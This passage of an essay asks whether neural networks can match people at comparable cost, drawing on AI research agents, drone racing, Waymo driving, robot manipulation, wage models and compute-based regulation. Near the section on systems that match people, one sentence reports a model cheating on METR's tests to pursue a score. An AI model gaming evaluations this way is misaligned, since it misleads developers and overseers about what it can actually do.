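In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement over a whole project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with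 scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents gave up on good ideas after weak tests on small or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

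Gaps in the written record could explain some of these failures. People have written a great deal about what a researcher can do in a week but hardly anything about what an agent can do in one, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that this is why the agents managed their time badly. Other failures have nothing to do with tacit knowledge. For example, both papers exceeded a page limit that the agents had been told about explicitly.

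Two papers are a small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written the results, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI would soon automate its own development. But a second run of one project, using GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, failed in much the same way.

AI agents can do much better when a problem has a clear score. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents outperformed human researchers on a well-specified problem in AI safety. Even with a score, agents may use unimaginative methods, as they did on NanoGPT, where most of their changes were small adjustments to settings.

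A reliable judge of open-ended research could supply the missing score, and developers could then train agents on it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers that served as the agents' own referees never recommended acceptance, which was right both times. But a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right, so a test of whether these reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones would have to include good papers.

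## Physical tasks

Riding a bicycle takes a body as well as the skill that Polanyi's cyclist can't put into words. A robot that keeps falling off a bicycle might have weak motors, a poor balance sensor or a bad controller (the program that turns sensor readings into movements). Only a bad controller counts against the assumption, which is about processing information.

One way to separate these causes is to have a person control the same machine using only its sensors. If the person succeeds where the network fails, the network or its training is at fault. If both fail, the body is probably the cause. The test puts people at a slight disadvantage because they have to get used to an unfamiliar body and lose their sense of touch.

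In October 2025, the journalist Joanna Stern watched a remote operator control NEO, a home robot made by the company 1X. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Because a person made all the decisions, nearly all of the delay came from the robot's body and the remote controls.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was difficult or impossible. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People therefore have large, highly refined brain circuits for seeing and walking but not for algebra, which is why they find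 algebra harder.

If the explanation is right, programs for movement will probably be hard to find, which matters for the claim about training. They may also need a lot of computation to run, which would cast doubt on the assumption itself.

The best-known evidence that physical tasks take a lot of computation comes from the cerebellum, which helps to control movement and contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But most of these are tiny granule cells with only about four inputs each. Their signals go mainly to some 15 million Purkinje cells, each with roughly 150,000 to 200,000 synapses. That makes about three trillion synapses in all, or 3% of the lower estimate for the whole brain. Under the mechanistic method, which counts signals through synapses, the cerebellum therefore has only a small share of the brain's computation unless its synapses are unusually active.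 The cerebellum also contributes to language and thought, so movement can't account for all of its neurons.

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and can fly, dodge a swatting hand and land on a ceiling, so agile movement can require very few neurons. Skilled handling of objects may require more. An African elephant's cerebellum has about 250 billion neurons, more than three times as many as a human's, possibly because the trunk is so hard to control.

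### What a body demands of its controller

A chatbot can pause for a second without harm, but a drone can fly 28 metres in that time. People react to something they see in about 200 milliseconds, and tighten their grip on a slipping object in less than half that time.

A robot that moves around also has to carry its power supply or rely on a radio link that may fail. Olin-Ammentorp points out that language models run efficiently because a data centre combines requests from many users, while a body has to deal with one place and one moment at a time. At the earlier figure of 1.5 joules to fetch all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model, a robot that ran such a model 50 times a second for itself alone would use 75 watts just to fetch parameters. A three-billion-parameter model would use about 7 watts.

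A robot also has to work with input that nobody has prepared for it. In Olin-Ammentorp's example, a driver turns a corner and notices a rumble from the front right wheel. A language model might diagnose the problem, but only after the driver has picked out that sound from everything else and described it in words.

Many physical mistakes, such as a robot breaking a glass, are also impossible to undo, whereas a coding agent can delete a bad file and start again.

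### Drone racing

Drone racing is close to an ideal test because people and networks fly similar machines. Human pilots wear a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera, so they never use touch or balance. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Swift that raced three champions on an indoor track and won 15 of 25 races.

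Swift has two parts. A vision system finds the corners of the gates in the camera picture and combines them with motion readings to estimate where the drone is. A small network then takes 31 numbers, including the drone's position and speed and the location of the next gate, and outputs the total thrust and three rates of turn. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, which rewarded progress towards the next gate and penalised crashes. The main training run took 50 minutes on a desktop workstation. The researchers then used about 50 seconds of recorded real flight to correct the simulator, and trained the network further.

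Swift and the human pilots each had advantages. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and had motion-sensor data that the pilots lacked. The pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's. Of Swift's ten losses, two came from being slower and eight from hitting a gate or the opponent.

Swift needed an external tracking system to collect its training data. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that did not use one. The drone won a tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating three human world champions in a row.

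| | Swift | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|
| Control network | 2 layers of 128 units | 3 layers of 64 units |
| Parameters, roughly | 21,000 | 10,000 |
| Vision computer | Jetson TX2 | Jetson Orin NX |
| Computer's rated power | 7.5–15 watts | 10–25 watts |
| Top speed | 22 m/s | 28 m/s |

MonoRace's control network runs 500 times a second on a 480 MHz processor, which takes about

2 × 10⁴ × 500 = 10⁷ FLOP/s,

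or a hundred-millionth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Finding the gates takes far more, but the whole vision computer can perform at most about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second. The earlier estimate for the visual cortex was 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The system therefore passes the factor-of-ten test on both computation and power, even if a pilot needs only a modest part of the brain.

The Delft team trained the network on simulated drones whose properties varied at random, often by 40% or more. This prepared it for a real drone that behaved differently from the simulated ones. The rest of the system also tolerated faults. In one flight, the drone completed the course even though half of its pictures were corrupted, and when hard turns overloaded its motion sensor, the software replaced the readings with predictions.

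The victory was narrower than it sounds, because none of the Delft drone's three human opponents recorded a finishing time, and in the final the drone didn't record one either. Its official semi-final time was 16.59 seconds, while the best human time in the published results was 19.14 seconds. But its speed came with lower reliability. One of its fastest controllers finished five of seven flights, while a slower one finished 88% of 43 flights.

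Bahnam and colleagues describe a map of the gates, which MonoRace used to predict what its camera should see, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, a report on the journal version, states that the drone had no preloaded map of the course. The drone also recognises gates by their rectangular shape, whereas a person could fly through round ones without retraining.

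A human pilot won the next contest. In January 2026, the world champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers. With the score at 4–4, the autonomous drone hit a gate and couldn't recover, according to an Arabic news report, Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. One of its developers told the paper that Kim could recover from a crash but the drone couldn't, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone could also throw it off course. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, only one completed the course cleanly.

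These are failures of the controller, since a person flying a similar drone copes with them. They look fixable by training, because Kaufmann and colleagues never trained Swift to recover from crashes. *On Your Own* (2025), a study of professional-level racing without external tracking, lists races with both people and robots among the field's open problems.

These systems may not count as neural networks. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes the champion-level systems as modular pipelines of classical algorithms, and proposes a network that works directly from camera images instead. But the classical parts mostly do small calculations, such as averaging two position estimates weighted by reliability. The circuit conversion described earlier could turn these parts into networks too, and they would add little to the total cost.

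### Driving

There is much more evidence on driving than on drone racing, and it comes from public roads. By September 2025, cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

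The result depends on how well the comparison matches the two groups. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained the method in a 2025 paper covering the first 56.7 million miles. They took human crash rates from the same areas and left out motorways, which Waymo's passenger service didn't yet use. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drove most, and allowed for minor injuries that people never report to the police. That last adjustment is uncertain, but crashes that set off an airbag are less likely to go unreported, and Waymo's rate for those was also about 80% lower than the human rate.

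Waymo's staff did this research, so outside data are useful. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26. The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive driver would do better. But the assumption compares networks with people as they are, so the average driver is a reasonable standard.

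Death rates take longer to compare because deaths are rare. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, a self-driving fleet that is no safer has a probability of at most e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. The US rate is about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that it was safer at that threshold.

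Waymo's cars also get occasional help from remote workers. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a request, and a person answers or suggests a path. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at dead traffic lights that a backlog formed and some cars blocked the road. Cruise, a rival that has since closed, said in 2023 that remote workers were assisting its cars 2–4% of the time.

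Remote help probably doesn't explain the low crash rate, because a worker who has to read a question and reply can't prevent a collision half a second away. But it hides how often the cars would get stuck on their own. A system that needs a person for 2% of its driving might match a driver on the other 98%, but it hasn't matched one at the whole job. Injury counts also miss some mistakes. Officials in Austin reported about 20 cases in 2025 of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses, which most drivers know not to do.

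The safety record is also relevant to the worry that networks fail over long periods. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per half a million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is around 17,000 hours of driving, or more than eight working years. Waymo's cars do at least as well as these drivers on serious crashes, although each trip is short and a mistake on one doesn't carry over to the next.

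Power use is harder to judge because Waymo doesn't publish it. Soumya Sudhakar and colleagues at MIT assumed 840 watts for a driverless car's computer in a 2023 study of emissions. That is 42 times the power of a brain, so it fails the factor-of-ten test, though it would pass if compared with a whole body, which uses about an eighth as much. Tesla's 2019 computer used about 72 watts, but it needed a driver to watch the road. An electric car uses around 7,500 watts to move at 30 miles an hour, so carmakers have had little reason to reduce the computer's power to 200 watts, the most that would pass the test against a brain.

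### Handling objects

The leading approach to general-purpose robots is the vision-language-action model. It starts with a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, and then learns to produce movements. π0, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, works as follows:

1. It cuts the pictures from up to three cameras into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
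2. It adds an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and the current angles of the robot's joints.
3. A network with three billion parameters processes all of this together.
4. A smaller network, with 300 million parameters, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a plan of 50 movements.
5. The robot carries out about half of the plan, which takes half a second, and the model makes a new one.

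Large models are too slow to decide on every movement separately, and developers have dealt with this in different ways:

| Model | Parameters | Runs per second | Movement commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (Google DeepMind, 2023) | 55 billion | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| OpenVLA (Stanford and others, 2024) | 7 billion | 6 | 6 |
| π0 (2024) | 3.3 billion | 2 | 50 |
| Helix (Figure, 2025) | 7 billion + 80 million | 7–9 and 200 | 200 |

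Helix uses its large network to understand the scene and its small one to control the joints.

These models use little computation by human standards. π0 turns three pictures into 768 tokens, so each run takes about 2 × 3 × 10⁹ × 768 ≈ 5 × 10¹² FLOP. Two runs a second take about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a hundredth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Each run takes 73 milliseconds on a gaming card rated at 450 watts, so the card is busy about 15% of the time and uses roughly 66 watts on average, excluding idle power.

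Neural networks still perform worse than people on physical tasks. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a model trained on data from about 100 homes, in homes that were not in its training data. It could put dishes in the sink, tidy clothes away and straighten a bed, but often needed several attempts. In November 2025, the company reported on π*0.6, which was also trained on its own attempts at tasks. People took over when the robot made a mistake, and a separate network estimated which actions had brought the robot closer to finishing. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. One robot running the model made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

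By April 2026, the series had reached π0.7. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present it in *π0.7* as a generalist model that users can steer, with emergent capabilities, which usually means abilities it wasn't directly trained for. But the company builds and sells these models and chooses the chores in its own demonstrations.

Results were weaker in an independent contest, the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, such as cleaning up after a party. The winning entry, based on π0.5, scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The organisers had supplied 10,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the same simulated robot. These don't give a human success rate, because the organisers could leave out failed attempts. But people completed all 50 tasks with the robot, so its body was good enough to do them.

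### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks that trying to teach human-shaped robots by showing them videos of people at work will fail, however much money companies spend on it. He made this argument in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Figure and Tesla had both announced plans to train robots this way.

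He argues that machine learning succeeded in speech, images and text where engineers had already found a way to pick out the useful part of the signal. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed. Image networks had a built-in structure, modelled on the visual cortex, that treated a cat the same way wherever it appeared in the picture. Language models receive text already split into tokens. Nobody has developed anything similar for touch, because people have never had a technology for recording touch and playing it back.

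Human hands rely heavily on touch. Brooks cites an estimate of about 17,000 pressure sensors in the hairless skin of one hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment by Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numbed, she dropped matches and took four times as long.

Brooks's history of machine learning is only partly convincing. Careful preparation of the data helped early networks learn, but later ones needed less of it. In 2020, Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook trained a speech network, wav2vec 2.0, directly on raw sound. DINOv3 works from patches of a picture and lacks most of the built-in structure that Brooks describes.

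The stronger part of his argument is that video doesn't record forces. Two people can hold an egg in ways that look identical while one of them is about to crush it. A network can sometimes infer the forces from how an object bends or slips, but no amount of learning can recover them when the video shows no sign of them.

How often that is good enough depends on the task. Surgeons have used the da Vinci surgical robot since 2000, and although most versions have given them no sense of force, they can still sew up wounds by judging the tension by eye. The woman with numb fingertips also managed to light her match, and taking four times as long is within the factor of ten. However, both she and the surgeons had learned their skills with touch.

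A reader of the essay raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and wouldn't be enough for factory work or nursing. For example, he said nobody without touch could reach into the inside pocket of a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

Robots trained by other methods have had some success. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. The system used cameras and sensors inside the cube, but the hand had no touch sensors. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at cubes that needed 15 turns, but only 20% at the hardest ones. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Physical Intelligence's robots fold laundry with simple two-fingered grippers and cameras. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie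 Holson, who accepts that learning from demonstrations works for towels and T-shirts, since they need little force and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Holson's list of harder challenges includes hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out.

Some developers are adding touch sensors to robot hands. Brooks praises an MIT device in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand and guides it while it records data from its touch sensors. In October 2025, a month after Brooks's essay appeared, Figure announced a robot with fingertip sensors that the company says can detect a weight of three grams.

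Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most learn to go directly from what they sense now to what they do next, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. π0.5 does something a little like planning when it writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", before working out the movements.

None of this implies that dexterity needs a network that is expensive to run. If each of the hand's 17,000 sensors sent 100 readings a second, the network would receive 1.7 million numbers a second. MonoRace's vision network processes 13 million pixels a second on a computer that draws at most 25 watts. Brooks's objection is mainly about missing sensors and data, so it counts against the training claim and the usefulness of today's robots more than against the running claim.

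### Data, hardware or computation

Robotics has far less training data than language modeling. Kimi K2's training text contains about 1.2 × 10¹³ words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 800 million hours, or about 90,000 years, to read it. The roboticist Ken Goldberg made a similar estimate in 2025 and called the difference robotics' "100,000-year data gap". π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. In November 2025, Generalist AI announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling things. That is 31 years, about 1/3,000 of the time needed to read Kimi K2's text.

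But a 20-year-old has been awake for only about 117,000 hours. The largest collection of robot data is already more than twice that long, so a lack of hours can't be the whole explanation. Part of the gap is that networks learn less efficiently than people, as they do with language. The hours also differ in quality, because a child feels what it touches and chooses what to try next, while a robot's data may show the same shirt being folded hundreds of times.

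Driving was easier to learn partly because it avoids this problem. Cars can record what their drivers see and do during ordinary journeys, and a driving system controls little more than steering and speed and has to avoid contact with other objects. Drone racing can be simulated accurately and has a clear score. Simulators are much less accurate for cloth, food and wet dishes.

Hardware explains another part of the gap. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, and the standard robot hand is still the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s. Full-sized walking robots are also dangerous when they fall, and he advises staying three metres away from them. He estimates that doubling a robot's size multiplies the energy needed for its movements by eight. The human body's mechanics also reduce how much control its movements need. Springy tendons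 store energy from one step to the next, and engineers have built purely mechanical legs that walk down a gentle slope with no computer or motor. A network that controls a stiff metal body may therefore have a harder task than a brain does.

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, though, people completed the tasks with the same simulated robot, so the winning network's failures came from its design or its training, not from the robot's hands. Household work may need a far larger network than π0.5, and nobody has shown otherwise. But a network could use 100 times as much computation as π0 before it reached Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, and 1,000 times as much before it failed the factor-of-ten test.

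Neural networks have roughly matched the best human pilots at flying a drone around a known course. With occasional human help, they also crash less than the average driver on the city streets where Waymo operates. They are well behind people at general housework, and further behind at work that requires feeling what can't be seen. Progress on housework seems to be limited mainly by a lack of useful training data, and progress on touch-dependent work by a lack of sensors as well. The evidence that a lack of computing power limits either is weak.

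## What the assumption implies for systems that match people

A capability-matching system does everything a given person or workforce can do, at least as well. The assumption is about single tasks, but it can also apply to a whole job, because deciding what to do next, given everything that has happened so far, is an information-processing task too. One network could make these decisions and others could carry them out. Since a person does only a few things at once, only a few networks would need to run at once. If each network cost at most ten times as much as a person while it ran, the whole system would cost at most roughly ten times as much too. All the networks would have to be stored, but ten thousand networks of one gigabyte each would fit on a hard disk.

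If only the existence claim holds, a capability-matching system is possible in principle, but it might be as impractical as the lookup table for ten-second sound clips. If the running claim also holds, anyone who had the system could run it on a realistic amount of hardware. Whether they would want to depends on which resource is used to compare it with a person. Ten times a person's wage is too much for most employers, but ten times a brain's electricity costs only about two cents an hour. If the training claim holds too, developers can produce the system as they produce other networks, by collecting data and paying for computation. The system would still need a good enough body to do physical work.

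None of these claims gives a date. McCarthy thought in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough, but even if he was right, nobody has found the necessary program in the half century since. Carlsmith points out in his report for Open Philanthropy that training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't know how to write. A forecast therefore has to estimate what training requires as well as what the finished system needs to run.

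The claims also don't specify which design or data would work, and they don't imply that the resulting system would behave safely. A network that spots fraud as well as an accountant has also learned a lot about how to commit it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests shows that a capable system may pursue a score in ways its developers didn't want.

### How many people a cluster could match

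If the running claim holds, a simple sum gives the number of people that a group of computers could match at once:

human-equivalents = computation of the fleet / computation per person.

A cluster of 200,000 H100-class chips, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, performs 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 700 watts each, the chips draw 140 megawatts.

| Computation per person (FLOP/s) | Human-equivalents | Chip power for each |
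|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 20 million | 7 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 200,000 | 700 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 2,000 | 70,000 watts |

Given the uncertainty about the brain, one cluster could replace the workforce of a large country or only that of a single factory. The calculation also understates the work done, because chips run continuously, so each human-equivalent does the work of more than four employees working 2,000 hours a year.

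Other omissions, such as memory, make the estimate too high. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cluster has 16 million gigabytes. If every human-equivalent needed its own 1,000-gigabyte network, about the size of Kimi K2, only 16,000 would fit, however little computation each one used. Copies that share parameters avoid this limit, but copies that have learned different things on the job would have to store at least their differences.

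The chips also rarely reach their peak speed. An H100 can fetch about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory. If it fetches each eight-bit parameter to serve one user, it performs two operations per byte, or about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is less than 1% of its peak. Serving hundreds of users together avoids most of this slowdown, as long as they all use the same network.

The biggest omission is the software, because without a network that can do a person's job, the number of human-equivalents is zero. In February 2024, OpenAI reported that its models generated 100 billion words a day, as much as 31,000 copies would write running continuously at 50 tokens a second. This wasn't equivalent to 31,000 extra employees, because those models could do only small parts of most jobs.

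### What would happen to wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn if computers could do all valuable work. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, defines artificial general intelligence as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computation. This includes physical work done by computer-controlled machines. His definition is weaker than the claim that neural networks can match people at comparable cost, because the amount of computation could be enormous.

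In his model, people and computers can both contribute to a task:

work done = human labour + computation / α,

where α is the computation needed to replace one unit of human labour. He also assumes that the supply of computation grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all labour and computation doubles output.

Once computers do some of a task, hiring another person for it saves α units of computation, so the person is worth what that computation could earn elsewhere. An employer who had to pay more would use a computer instead. Wages stop rising with output, though they stay above zero because computation remains scarce.

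Suppose 100 people make a product that needs equal amounts of design and checking. A computer needs one unit of computation to replace a person at design and three to replace one at checking. Before computers, 50 people design, 50 check, and they make 50 products. Afterwards they all do best to check, because that saves the most computation. Each product takes four units of computation in all, and the 100 people save 300 units, so

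output = (computation + 300) / 4.

| Units of computation | Products | Products paid as wages | Wage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 500 | 200 | 75 | 37.5% |
| 3,700 | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |
| 39,700 | 10,000 | 75 | 0.75% |

Wages rise by half and then stop, while output grows 200-fold and nearly all of it goes to whoever owns the computers.

The running claim would give a rough figure for the cap. In 2023, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $2.50 an hour. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a network needs up to ten times as much, replacing a person costs up to $25 an hour. Across the range of estimates for the brain, the cap runs from 25 cents to $2,500 an hour. It also depends on the price of computation, which could change a great deal. If chips that perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could earn $40 an hour doing something else, the $25 cap would rise to $400.

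The wage share might take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the world's computers performed about 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2023. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person, that is equivalent to a million people, so computing power would have to grow 8,000-fold to match a population of eight billion. By his figures, it grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that rate, 8,000-fold growth would take about 20 more years.

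Restrepo also argues that in competitive markets, workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He accepts that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land and energy, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, consider the gain to workers much less certain. Even if full automation is better for workers than no automation, it may not be better than today's partial automation. They add that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how the economy divides its income, so workers might not receive the value of what they produce. These seem like stronger objections than the claim that some work is irreplaceably human. People want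 to watch humans, not machines, run marathons, but that kind of work can't support everyone else's wages.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether computation can keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Shortages of materials such as rare earth minerals may limit growth. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by 8% a year in 2008–2013, although graphics chips have kept improving for longer.

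How suddenly wages change depends on which part of the assumption fails first. If developers know how to automate a job but lack the computation, Restrepo expects computers to take over its tasks gradually. If computation is plentiful but the right network is missing, wages can drop suddenly when somebody finds it. The evidence on housework and local knowledge points to missing data and training methods more than missing computation, so a sudden drop is more likely for those jobs.

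### When a few tasks stay out of reach

Suppose networks match people at 95% of all work, measured in hours, and every product needs the other 5% in a fixed proportion. Even if the 95% became free, people would still have to do the rest. Output could grow by at most

1 / share of hours that still need people = 1 / 0.05 = 20 times,

and only if everyone moved into the remaining work. If nobody else could learn it, output wouldn't grow at all, and the few people who already did it would become very well paid. If a third of all hours still needed people, the limit would be threefold.

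On GDPval, checking a model's work cost about a quarter as much as doing the task. If a person always has to check, even a perfect model lets each expert finish only about four times as much work.

Most production is more flexible than this. A builder who is short of electricians can use prefabricated walls with the wiring already inside. In a common economic model of such flexibility, output is proportional to

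(automated work)^0.95 × (human work)^0.05.

Increasing the automated work 100-fold then raises output 79-fold even if human work doesn't increase, and there is no upper limit.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if endless growth requires ever more of it or an ever higher price for it. Both examples qualify, so a bottleneck in his sense doesn't have to stop growth. His likely bottlenecks include energy, food, logistics, science and national security. He calls other work supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests that this may include hospitality, the arts, judging court cases and academic economics. People may keep such jobs indefinitely, but their wages still can't exceed the cost of the computation that would replace them.

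A system that fails at 5% of tasks could transform the economy or barely change it. The effect depends less on the number of tasks it fails at than on how many hours they take, how many products need them, and how easily people can work around them. Thompson and colleagues argue that automating only some tasks could be enough for unlimited growth, if people will accept more of some goods in place of others.

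### Networks that cost a thousand times more

The assumption could also fail on cost alone. If a network cost 1,000 times as much as a person who earns $100 an hour, a 2,000-hour year of work would cost $200 million. A buyer would need a reason to choose it over the person, such as speed or secrecy. If the network finished the project 300 days sooner, and each day was worth $1 million, it would be the better choice, provided that extra people couldn't speed up the work. A government might also choose the network because it didn't trust anyone it could hire.

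Such expensive systems could matter most in research, because a discovery is paid for once and can then be used any number of times. They might even find cheaper networks. But they would have to do research that people can't do, or can't do fast enough, because there would be no point in matching an available researcher at 1,000 times the cost.

The gap might not last. It would close in a little over four years if prices fell fivefold a year, or in more than 13 years if they fell by 40% a year. But cheap computation may not be enough to make automation cheaper than people. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and others, in which people remain cheaper for some tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. A small firm may use a custom system too rarely to repay the cost of building it.

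### The forecast of less than 1% by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argue in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) that running costs are one of several reasons to expect a long wait. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, and by "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than people cost. They list ten steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones succeed:

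| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Developers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
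| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give 0.4%.

The cost step has the lowest odds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. To reach $25 an hour, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Better chips alone probably wouldn't achieve that, since at 8% growth a year, performance per dollar would rise only about fivefold in 20 years. Most of the reduction would have to come from networks that need less computation than the brain.

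Their estimate for the brain now looks far too high as a guide to what networks need. It allows one to ten million FLOP for each spike through a synapse. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, one hour of human-level work would take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Yet when GPT-5 completed programming tasks that take people one to two hours, it typically used about $1.29 of tokens. Chip prices could not plausibly have fallen enough between 2023 and 2025 to explain the difference.

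Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't claim every task needs this much. They accept that AI already beats people at some tasks, and distinguish cheap but uneven AI from the kind they are forecasting. No system yet does nearly all valuable work at any price, so nobody can say the third step has succeeded. But the work agents can already do gives little reason to expect the remaining work to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour.

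Correcting the cost estimate alone doesn't make an early date likely. If the third step were certain, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Even if the first three steps were all certain, which is close to accepting the whole assumption, the total would be only about 10%, because the robots, the factories and everything that could go wrong would still be uncertain.

Critics of the forecast object to multiplying the odds of so many steps. AI that did research well could speed up work on robots, chips and lowering its own running costs, so success at one step would make the others much more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their odds already account for this, since each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Multiplying them is therefore valid, but the individual odds may still be wrong. A 60% chance of good, cheap robots, for example, is hard to judge because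 it assumes a world where AI already learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour.

### Regulating by amount of computation

At the other extreme, Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run a human-level system. He allows developers a few years to make the system efficient after they learn how to build it. His upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is at least a million times lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate.

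The difference matters for laws that use computation to decide which systems need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. If a single human-equivalent needed 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s to run, a cluster of 200,000 H100-class chips could run two at most. Inspectors could easily find a cluster that size by its power lines, so limits on hardware would work well.

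If Byrnes is right, a system that matches people could run on a computer at home. Training it might also take less computation than the legal thresholds. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 160 times below the EU's threshold. If developers could train a network as efficiently as a child learns, and split the work between machines, a thousand gaming cards could finish in nine days at peak speed. Current methods need far more computation, so the largest models today do exceed the thresholds. Byrnes doubts that high training costs would give much protection anyway, because he expects the parameters to leak eventually, and adapting a trained network takes much less computation than training one.

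*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* looks for a safe limit on computer hardware between a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, and the ten fastest supercomputers. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much uranium they can safely put together, and the post suggests a similar formula that would use a computer's design, speed, memory and running time to determine whether it could become dangerous. Nobody has such a formula. Estimates of the computing power needed to match one person range from below 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and any limit strict enough to be safe on Byrnes's view would ban ordinary gaming computers.

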